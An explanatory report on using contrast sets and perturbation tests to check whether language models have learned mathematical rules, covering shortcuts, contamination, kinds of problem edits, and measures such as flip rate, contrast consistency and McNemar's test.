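# Contrast sets and perturbation tests of mathematical reasoning in language models

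## Why test a model on altered copies of a problem?

Researchers use contrast sets and perturbation tests to find out whether a language model has learned a mathematical rule. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can continue a mathematics problem with a solution. Researchers take a set of test problems, make one controlled change to each (a *perturbation*), and compare the model's scores on the original and changed problems. The original problems are the *static set*, and the *score gap* is the score on the static set minus the score on the changed problems, in percentage points. Some perturbations, such as renaming a variable, don't change the mathematics, but others do, and the researcher must then work out the correct answer again.

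A simple problem shows why altered copies are useful. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses one in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he ends up with 11. A model that outputs 11 may have multiplied 2 by 3 and added 5 because that fits the story. It may instead multiply the last two numbers and add the first whatever the story is. That is a *shortcut*, a simple pattern that gives right answers on the static set without the rule being tested. Or the model's training text may have contained the problem and its answer, which is *contamination*. If Roger instead starts with 5 cans of 3 balls and buys 2 loose balls, the right answer is 17, but the shortcut and the stored answer both still give 11.

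### The usual tests of mathematics

Many of the static sets come from two public collections of problems, or benchmarks, called GSM8K and MATH. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The language models of that year solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the MATH problems.

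GSM8K and MATH are each split into *training data* (7,500 problems in each), which a model may learn from, and *test data* (about 1,000 problems in GSM8K and 5,000 in MATH), which researchers hold back to test the model on new problems. The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of test problems with a correct final answer. Grading only the final answers misses faulty reasoning, though perhaps not often. When Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers that one model gave to GSM8K problems, they found sound reasoning in all but two.

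Test results also depend on how the model is trained and prompted. *Fine-tuning* means further training on examples of the task, which changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In *few-shot prompting*, the researcher puts a few solved examples before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists as an advantage of this method that the model has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one narrow dataset. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps written before the answer. A fine-tuned model of Cobbe and colleagues solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when it gave the answer directly.

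Scores have risen a lot since then. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, ranked 158 benchmarks by how much they still reveal about models released between 2025 and April 2026, and GSM8K came 140th. It ranked low partly because few developers still report it, but the scores they do report average about 92% when more capable models are given more weight. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to separate them reliably. They add that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task, but a high score alone does not show whether they have.

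### Shortcuts and contamination

Testing a model on held-out data helps catch one that has only memorized its training examples, but it does little to catch shortcuts, because the test problems normally come from the same source as the training problems and share their regularities. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the shapes' positions and nothing useful about their appearance.

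Test data are *in-distribution* when they have the same arrangement as the training data because the same process produced both. They are *out-of-distribution* when they differ from the training data in some systematic way. A rule about shape and a rule about position get the same score on every in-distribution test, so more such tests will not distinguish them.

Contamination defeats the held-back test more directly. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra training in mathematics, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6% of the problems. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released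 after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that when a model is shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, more than a third of the problems have eight words or fewer left to complete, and that loose scoring of the continuation raises false alarms. Exact matching at 60%, the basis of the 54.6% figure, raised none on 60 recent competition problems. The paper also found that two models fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Math family completed hardly any MATH-500 problems, although their parent models had very probably seen them. A model's failure to complete the problems is therefore weak evidence that it was not trained on them or derived from a model that was.

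There is also a middle case between recalling a leaked answer and reasoning through a problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen ten thousand. Even if no test problem leaked to the second model, its next solution may be closer to filling in a familiar pattern than to working out the answer.

An altered copy partly avoids this difficulty because the researcher does not need to know what was in the training data. If the alteration changes the correct answer, a model that repeats a memorized answer to the original problem will be wrong.

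### What a contrast set is

The term *contrast set* comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They worked on language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and criticized datasets for *systematic gaps*, meaning kinds of example that rarely occur because of the habits of the people who write them. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the answer is yes. A model can exploit this pattern, and the test won't reveal this because a random split puts the same gap into the training and test data. Collecting more examples in the same way reproduces the gap.

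Filling every gap is hopeless. Gardner and colleagues proposed to fill in the surroundings of individual test examples instead, and they define this with a little geometry. Think of every possible problem as a point x, with its correct answer y as a label. The *decision boundary*, in their usage, is the division of this whole space into labels. Choose one test example x, the *pivot*, a measure d of how different two problems are, and a small distance ε. The *local decision boundary* around the pivot is then the set

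{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

that is, all the problems close to x, each with its own correct answer. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, and normally most of the sampled answers y′ differ from y. In the tennis-ball example the pivot has the label 11 and its altered neighbour has the label 17.

A model is *contrast consistent* on C(x) if its prediction ŷ equals y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in the set. The score for a dataset, also called contrast consistency, is the share of contrast sets that the model gets entirely right. In their experiments, Gardner and colleagues also required a correct answer on the pivot. The criterion is strict because a model that always gives the same answer in some neighbourhood will be right about part of it, and would get credit for that part under ordinary accuracy.

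The definition leaves open the distance d and the way of choosing the sample. Gardner and colleagues leave both to experts, preferably the people who made the dataset, because they know which abilities it was supposed to test. They advise against using crowd workers, because these distinctions are hard to explain to them, and against automatic rules, because a program that could reliably move a question across the boundary would usually have to be able to do the task already. This last objection is weaker in mathematics, where a program can often recompute the answer. Relying on experts also means that "close" has no fixed meaning, so consistency scores from two datasets are not directly comparable.

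They also kept models out of the writing process because they wanted the contrast sets to describe the task. An annotator who watches a model's outputs while editing will drift towards edits that this particular model gets wrong, and the resulting set will reflect that model's quirks. A contrast set still samples only a few points near each pivot, so a good score on it cannot prove that a model has learned the rule.

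### Older relatives

Linguists have long used *minimal pairs*, two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, like "pat" and "bat". Such a pair shows that the two sounds are distinct in that language. Gardner and colleagues present their method as an extension of this idea that replaces the pair with a set and adds a score for getting the whole set right.

Adversarial examples resemble contrast sets but work almost the opposite way, because the researcher searches for a change that alters the model's output but not the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with questions about short passages. In one example, a model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. After the researchers added a sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number in an invented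 "Champ Bowl", the model answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

How much a model's score drops in such a test depends on how hard the researcher looks for a weakness. Jia and Liang's main method tried up to five sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one, which lowered the Jeff Dean model's score from 80.0 to 34.2. With one randomly chosen sentence, the same model scored 46.9. So more than a quarter of the drop came from picking the sentence that hurt this model most, the kind of bias Gardner and colleagues meant to avoid.

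### Ten datasets, and DROP in particular

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, with up to about 1,000 altered examples in each. Each alteration usually took one to three minutes to make. For every dataset, they chose a model that was among the best at the time, or close to it, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on the original test set and the contrast set.

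| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
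| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| QUOREF | Questions that turn on who a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Typical durations, frequencies and orders of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

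The rows use different metrics, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. Every model scored lower on the altered questions. Consistency has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because a model with low accuracy must also have low consistency. The MC-TACO model got 14.0% of the altered questions right, and each set has one altered question, so its consistency could not have been above 14.0%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) adjusts for accuracy and finds that the model's 8.0% consistency is higher than an equally accurate model's in 95.2% of cases.

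DROP is the dataset closest to arithmetic, and it shows the largest gap, 25.7 points. Crowd workers wrote its roughly 96,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games or accounts of wars (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Answers are scored by *F1*, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced). If the answer is "Don Mueller" and the model outputs "Mueller", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.67. A wrong number scores zero even if other words overlap. For the consistency figure, Gardner and colleagues required an F1 above 0.8 on every member of a set.

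To keep out easy questions, Dua and colleagues let workers submit only questions that an existing model failed to answer, but the questions still allowed shortcuts. The most common answer to a "How many" question is 2, and when a question is about the order of events, the passage usually describes the events in the order they happened. Gardner and colleagues edited the problems by adding steps of reasoning, inverting part of a question's meaning (for example, changing "shortest" to "longest"), and re-ordering events.

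A question from DROP illustrates the re-ordering. In the passage, King Charles sails to Castile in 1517 and travels to Barcelona in 1518, and the question is where he went first. Swapping the two dates changes the answer to Barcelona, but a model that picks whichever place the passage mentions first will still answer Castile.

On a sample of 100 edited questions, the model scored 67.5 F1 where the edit added reasoning steps, 53.2 where it inverted the meaning and 47.3 where it re-ordered events. If the model simply struggled with long calculations, it should have scored lowest on the questions with added steps. The pattern fits better with the model using a shortcut, especially as the added steps imitated questions that were common in the training data. However, only about 25 of the questions involved re-ordering, so the 20-point difference between added steps and re-ordered events is roughly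 one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

Models may score lower on the altered questions because those questions are harder or contain editors' mistakes, in which case anyone would do worse on them. To check this, Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, with at least 100 original questions and as many altered ones, and nobody answered questions that they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on QUOREF, while the models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1. Added difficulty therefore explains little of the models' drop on IMDb and ROPES and about a quarter of it on PERSPECTRUM, but it could account for nearly half on QUOREF. The check did not cover DROP. Expert readers scored 96.4 F1 on its original questions, according to Dua and colleagues, but nobody measured them on the altered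 ones, so the 25.7-point drop on that dataset may partly reflect extra difficulty.

The scores in the table come from 2020 models, most of which were small by later standards and had been fine-tuned for one dataset each, so the scores don't show how a current model would do on the same questions. However, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) still lists DROP among the datasets that challenge current systems. The paper also reports that the DROP contrast sets had too few edits about time, and it describes generating new ones from passages that contain dates.

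## Which changes preserve the mathematics and which alter it?

Most of the edits to DROP changed the correct answer. Other tests change details that should not affect the answer, such as the names of people in a story. A wrong output means different things in the two cases, so researchers need to know which kind of change they have made.

### Two kinds of change

Write y(x) for the correct answer to a problem x, and T(x) for the problem after a change T. Under a *semantics-preserving perturbation*, T(x) asks for the same unknown as x, with the same quantities and the same relations between them, and only the presentation differs. The answer therefore has to stay the same:

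y(T(x)) = y(x).

A *semantics-altering perturbation* changes a quantity, a relation or the question. To grade the model's output, the researcher then needs a way to find the correct answer, y(T(x)), such as applying a formula to the new numbers or having a person solve the new problem.

*Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022) sorts its changes in much the same way. It makes them automatically, so as a safeguard it alters a number only if the number suits the change and can be matched to exactly one place in the text. If the number 5 appears twice in a problem, the program can't determine which 5 affects the answer.

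Software testers had a similar idea before language models existed. They often don't know the right output for every input, which *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) calls the oracle problem. They can still check a *metamorphic relation*, which *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines as a property that involves two or more inputs and the program's outputs for them. For a semantics-preserving perturbation, the relation is that the outputs must be equal. Altering perturbations can have such relations too. If a problem only adds and subtracts, doubling every number must double the answer. A tester can check this without knowing either answer, but a model that outputs 8 and 16 will pass even if the right answers are 7 and 14. Mathematics benchmarks usually come with answers, so researchers can check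 correctness as well.

### Problem, answer, method and difficulty

A change can affect the mathematical problem, its answer, the method of solving it and its difficulty, and these don't always change together. In the table, "difficulty" means how hard the problem is for a person who knows the mathematics. The test is meant to show whether the new version is harder for a model.

| Change | Example | Problem | Answer | Method | Difficulty |
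|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | x + 3 = 9 becomes k + 3 = 9 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Swapping the sides of an equation | x + 3 = 9 becomes 9 = x + 3 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rewording | "How many are left?" becomes "How many remain?" | Same | Same | Same | About the same |
| Adding a distractor (a statement with no bearing on the answer) | "The pencils are red." | Same | Same | Same | Same or higher |
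| New numbers | 12 − 5 becomes 20 − 8 | Different | Usually different | Usually the same | Can change |
| A new operation | 12 − 5 becomes 12 × 5 | Different | Usually different | Different | Can change |
| A changed condition | x² = 9 with x positive becomes x² = 9 with x negative | Different | Usually different | Can change | Can change |

Changing the numbers alters the problem, but the original solution steps usually still work. When they do, the change is a *method-preserving perturbation*. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) uses the more exact term "schema-preserving" for changing the numbers and recomputing the answer.

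Changing one number in a problem can make the original solution method stop working. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factors into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so its solutions are 2 and 3. If the 6 becomes a 5, the equation no longer factors over the whole numbers, and the solver needs the quadratic formula or an equivalent method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) deliberately makes changes like this and keeps them in a separate set from its simpler edits.

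Difficulty is the hardest of the four to control. Subtracting 1,876 from 4,003 takes the same method as subtracting 5 from 12, but there is more to get wrong. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the story of each problem, keeping its numbers, calculation and answer and aiming for similar difficulty. But they also ran three models on the rewritten problems and discarded many that all three solved, so the remaining set is probably harder than an unfiltered one would be. They then evaluated different models, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since models tend to find some of the same problems hard.

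### Changes that are easy to misclassify

A change can alter the mathematics of a problem without altering its answer. Replacing 2 + 2 with 2 × 2 changes the operation, but the answer is still 4. The sum a + b equals the product a × b exactly when (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1, and for whole numbers this happens only if both are 2 or both are 0. Such cases are rare, but a model that ignores the new operation will still answer them correctly. A researcher testing whether a model notices the change should therefore leave out pairs with equal answers.

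Renaming a variable can go wrong because some letters already have a meaning. The expression x² + 1 has no fixed value, but if x becomes i, most readers will take i for the imaginary unit and conclude that i² + 1 is 0. The derivative of xᵗ with respect to t is xᵗ ln x, but if x becomes e, the expression looks like the exponential function, whose derivative is eᵗ. The new name may also already belong to another variable in the problem. Renaming x to y in x + y = 10 gives y + y = 10, which has one unknown instead of two.

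In *A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers*, Meadows, Valentino and colleagues (2023) avoid some of these problems by building equations without the letters i, e, d and O. They then replace each symbol with its own Greek letter, so that E(n, x) = n + x becomes α(β, γ) = β + γ. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) alter problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. They leave π and e unchanged and reject any new name that the problem already uses.

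Swapping the sides of an equation preserves its meaning when the equals sign states that two things are equal, as it does in the equations of Meadows and colleagues. In many programming languages, however, the equals sign assigns a value. If a is 1 and b is 2, the instruction a = b makes both 2, while b = a makes both 1. Swapping the sides may therefore change the answer to a problem that contains code.

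Rewording is the least certain of the preserving changes because it depends on how people read a sentence. Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions*, give a problem in which the speaker has two apples and "Sam has three more". In the reworded version, the speaker sees two wombats and a friend sees another three. Hong and colleagues intend both to mean 2 + 3. But "three more" can also mean three more than the speaker, in which case Sam has five apples and the total is seven. A model that outputs 7 for the apples and 5 for the wombats may therefore have interpreted both texts correctly.

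### Loose labels in the literature

Papers do not use these words consistently, and sometimes the description of a dataset contradicts its examples. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Plus-BN*, translated into Bengali a collection of altered GSM8K problems called GSM-Plus, which has eight variants of each original. They write that all eight keep the original answer. In their own example, a shirt takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, so it takes 3 bolts in total. Here is what the eight variants do to that answer:

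| Variant | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 bolts of blue fibre instead of 2 | 4.5 |
| 200 bolts instead of 2 | 300 |
| "0.5 times as many" instead of "half as many" | 3 |
| Each bolt costs $12; find the total cost | $36 |
| The total is 3 bolts; find the number of blue bolts | 2 |
| The same problem in other words | 3 |
| An added price and discount, with the same question | 3 |
| "Some amount" of white fibre | Cannot be determined |

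Only three of the eight keep the original answer. The dataset stores a separate answer for each changed problem, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the grading. But anyone who relied on the description and graded the variants against the original answer would mark a model wrong for correctly answering 4.5.

Hao and colleagues call all their changes "equivalence-preserving", including "kernel rewrites", which change numbers and relations. One of their problems asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones. The rewrite replaces the two cones with a single shorter one, which changes the best ratio of height to radius from about 0.89 to about 1.55. They state elsewhere that these rewrites change the answer and preserve only the plan of the proof, so in this report's terms they are method-preserving alterations.

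Singh and colleagues call their variants "semantically" different because the story changes, for instance from a spreading plague to a spreading rumour, but the numbers and the calculation stay the same, so these changes preserve the mathematics. Hong and colleagues separate *representational* changes, which keep the logic of a problem, from *structural* ones, which alter the reasoning needed. They count a new value as structural, even though the original steps often still work. A reader who wants to compare score gaps from different papers has to look at the actual edits, because the names don't reliably show whether the mathematics changed.

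### A worked example

Three imagined solvers answer the problem "Ana has 12 pencils and gives 5 to Ben. How many are left?" The first has memorized that the answer to the pencil problem is 7. The second subtracts the smaller number from the larger whenever it sees the word "left". The third works out what happens to the pencils.

| Version | Correct answer | Recalls 7 | Subtracts at "left" | Models the situation |
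|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ana and Ben become Mia and Leo | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 pencils, of which she gives away 8 | 12 | **7** | 12 | 12 |
| "Ana has 12 pencils left after giving 5 to Ben. How many did she start with?" | 17 | **7** | **7** | 17 |

All three solvers get the original problem and the renamed version right. The solver that memorized the answer fails when the numbers change, but the keyword shortcut still works because subtraction is still correct. The shortcut fails only when the correct operation changes while the word "left" stays in the text. The three solvers get 50%, 75% and 100% of the versions right, but only the third gets credit when the versions are scored together as a contrast set.

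The two altered versions also test different steps in solving the problem. Following research on how children learn, *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) divides solving a word problem into understanding the text, planning the solution and carrying it out. With 20 and 8, the solver has to carry out the same plan on new numbers. In the last version, the arithmetic is about as easy as before, but the solver must see that the 12 is now what remains.

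People also make more mistakes on problems like the last one, where a keyword suggests the wrong operation, and their mistake is mostly to perform that operation. Failing this version is therefore good evidence that a solver relied on the keyword in this case. It doesn't show that the solver can never model such a situation, since people who understand subtraction sometimes fail it too.

None of the three solvers fails the version with new names. But a fourth solver could model the situation correctly when the names are familiar and lose track of the pencils when they are not. It would get every version with Ana and Ben right, including the altered ones, so only the renamed version would reveal the fault.

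### Oversensitivity and insensitivity

The fourth solver is *oversensitive*, meaning that its output changes when the correct answer doesn't. Preserving perturbations detect this fault. Altering perturbations detect *insensitive* solvers, such as the one that always recalls 7, whose output stays the same when the correct answer changes.

Neither kind of test is enough by itself. A program that outputs 7 for every problem is stable under every change that preserves the mathematics. A program that outputs random numbers will nearly always pass a test that only checks whether the output changes after an alteration. Requiring the right answer removes these extreme cases, but the program that always outputs 7 still has no score gap between an original problem whose answer is 7 and its renamed copies.

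*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Defences that made a classifier more stable under small, harmless changes also made it less accurate when a small change moved the input into another category. Some classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of stability failed in the same way, because the guarantee also covered changes that should have altered the output. The result doesn't show that language models face this trade-off with word problems, but it does give researchers who train a model to ignore small edits a reason to test it on edits that matter too.

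Both faults occur in language models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed names or number formats in 677 GSM8K problems, and the answers of three small open models flipped in 28.8% to 45.1% of cases. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found insensitivity in six stronger models that wrote programs. When they flipped a single quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") so that the task changed, only 54% of the programs failed the tests for the original task, as a correctly adapted program should. Broken programs would also have failed, so the share that adapted correctly may be below 54%.

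Failures are easier to interpret when a perturbation preserves the mathematics. As *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out, a grade-school word problem has a single numerical answer, so if accuracy changes when the meaning doesn't, disagreement about the right answer can't be the cause. When a perturbation alters the mathematics, a wrong output could come from the model's insensitivity to the change, from harder arithmetic or from a mistake in the new reference answer.

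### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the two kinds of test together in CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should alter the output in a known way. Both come from metamorphic testing, and neither requires the correct output for the original. CheckList also has *minimum functionality tests*, which check one skill using simple examples with known answers.

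The first task was to judge whether a message to an airline is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another shouldn't affect this, but Google's commercial system failed this invariance test in 20.8% of cases. A directional test added phrases such as "You are lame." to the messages. This should not make the output more positive, but the output became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

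In another of their tasks, the same edit can preserve the answer or change it, depending on where it is made. Given two questions, a model has to decide whether they ask the same thing. If a person's name changes in both questions, the answer should stay the same. If it changes in only one, the questions no longer match because they are about different people. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, which both had about 91% accuracy on the ordinary test. Both models were more often insensitive to name changes than oversensitive to them. BERT failed 35.1% of the cases with a change in only one question and 11.8% of those with a change in both, while RoBERTa failed 30.1% and 9.4%.

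A directional test of arithmetic could increase the number of pencils Ana gives away and check that fewer are left. This test is weaker than asking for the exact answer. A solver would pass if it output 11 when she gives away 5 and 10 when she gives away 6, although both outputs are wrong. In mathematics the researcher can usually compute the new answer, so tests that alter the mathematics can be stricter than CheckList's directional tests.

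### Separating the wording from the numbers and operations

In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) measure both faults with one set of definitions. They divide a word problem into its numbers N, the operations O that the text implies, and the rest of the wording S. If Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, N is (12, 13) and O is addition. N and O determine the correct result G = f_O(N), which is 25. The model's response is R.

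For a sound solver, N and O affect R only through G, and S has no effect at all. A model may depart from this if it is influenced by irrelevant words, or by how often certain numbers appeared in its training data. To find out, Stolfo and colleagues generate pairs of problems like these:

| What changes | Original | Changed version | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, and with them the result | 87 candies shared among 29 friends | 35 candies shared among 5 friends | 3 and 7 |
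| Numbers, with the result held fixed | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 and 130 |
| Wording only | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | A 6-ticket ride for 17 friends | 102 and 102 |
| Wording and operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles. How many has Charles? | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 more. How many has she now? | 17 and 29 |

Their simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the model's most probable answer changes. This share is called the *direct causal effect* when the correct result is held fixed, and the *total causal effect* when the result is free to change. A perfect solver would have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect close to 1, which might fall slightly short because new numbers sometimes give the old result by chance. A second measure uses the probabilities that the model gives to the correct results,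 so it can detect shifts too small to change the top answer.

The pair about whistles and shells also works against a keyword shortcut, since both problems contain "6 more" but one requires subtraction and the other addition. But the stories also differ, because the researchers could not change only the operation in their collection of problems. They could only estimate the operation's influence indirectly, by comparing the effect of changing wording and operation together with the effect of changing wording alone. The last version of the pencil problem isolates the change better, since the people, objects and numbers stay the same.

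Changing the numbers in a problem can alter the mathematics even when the result stays the same. 13 × 10 and 65 × 2 both equal 130, but they are different calculations, and a model may be able to do only one of them. If it outputs 130 for the first and 120 for the second, the direct effect includes this change, whether it comes from a preference for familiar numbers or an arithmetic error. Pairs that differ only in wording avoid this problem because their numbers and operations are identical.

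Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT-type models. Most of the smaller ones changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed, so their answers varied with the problem, but not in the right way. The largest GPT-3 models did far better on problems with two numbers. As a check, the researchers deleted the question from each problem so that a model could only guess, and the direct and total effects became about equal, as they should.

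Even the best results got much worse on problems with three numbers. When the numbers in a problem changed but the correct result did not, the GPT-3 model Davinci-003 changed its answer in 17% of the pairs with two numbers and 87% of those with three. The models had to answer without writing intermediate steps, so much of this instability may come from the difficulty of doing two operations at once. A model that writes out its steps could change its answer much less often on the same pairs.

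## How is the gap between original and altered problems measured?

Stolfo and colleagues counted how often a model's answer changed. Most other studies count right and wrong answers. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Five measures

For each pair of an original problem and its variant, there are four possible outcomes. Here are the results of two imaginary models on 100 pairs each:

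| | Right both times (a) | Right only on the original (b) | Right only on the variant (c) | Never right (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 84 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Both models score 90% on the static set and 84% on the perturbed set, so measures that use only these two scores can't tell them apart. The others can. With n for the number of pairs, the five common measures are:

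| Measure | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap (the score gap) | (b − c)/n | 6 points | 6 points |
| Relative drop | (b − c)/(a + b) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Flip rate | b/(a + b) | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Contrast consistency | a/n | 80% | 84% |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of problems with every variant right | 84% | 84% |

The *relative drop* is the gap divided by the static score. The *flip rate* is the share of solved originals whose variants the model fails. The two are equal only if the model solves no variant whose original it failed, as with Model 2. *Worst-case accuracy* differs from the ordinary perturbed score only when each problem has several variants. It resembles contrast consistency, but the variants need not have different answers.

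The choice between the absolute gap and the relative drop matters when models start from different scores. If one model falls from 90% to 84% and another from 30% to 24%, both have a gap of 6 points, but the relative drops are 6.7% and 20%, so the weaker model looks three times as fragile. Comparing the relative increase in errors reverses the order, because the stronger model's errors rise by 60% (from 10 to 16 per hundred problems) and the weaker model's by about 9% (from 70 to 76). None of these measures is right for every purpose, so a ranking of models by fragility isn't very informative if it holds on only one measure.

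Papers also define the flip rate differently. Han and colleagues, who changed names and number formats, divided the number of flips by the number of all pairs instead of the number of solved originals. For Model 1, that would give 10% instead of 11.1%. They don't report how many pairs changed from wrong to right, so readers can't calculate the score gap from their flip rates. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts changes in both directions as flips, which gives 14% for Model 1.

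### What a paired test adds

Suppose the change to the problems has no effect on accuracy. When a model gets only one version of a problem right, that version is then as likely to be the variant as the original, as in a coin toss. Model 1 has 14 such pairs, and in 10 of them it failed the variant. The probability that 14 fair tosses come out at least this unevenly, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1)/2¹⁴ ≈ 0.18,

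where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 heads. Model 2 has six such pairs and failed the variant in all of them, so p = 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03. By the usual convention, a result is *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05. The same 6-point gap is therefore significant for Model 2 and not for Model 1.

This is the exact form of *McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947. McNemar used the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) with an approximation that works well when many pairs differ. Here the approximation would give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.014, both too low. Kübler and colleagues use the exact form to check whether a compressed model has become worse than the original, but the arithmetic is the same for one model tested on two versions of a problem. They test for a change in one direction only, which would halve the p-values here. A researcher who wants a one-sided test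 should choose it before seeing the results.

Error bars also show the benefit of pairing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar problems. The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For a score s on n problems, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 3.0 points for a static score of 90% and 3.7 for a perturbed score of 84%. If the static and perturbed problems were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.0² + 3.7²), or about 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate) would then run from −3 to 15 points for both models.

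But the original and altered problems are related, because a hard original usually has a hard variant. Miller recommends first taking the difference within each pair (1, 0 or −1), then computing the standard error of these differences. For Model 1, the standard error is 3.7 points and the confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 13.3. For Model 2, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval runs from 1.3 to 10.7, which excludes zero. These formulas use a large-sample approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against for tests with fewer than a few hundred problems, so the exact test is safer with 100 pairs.

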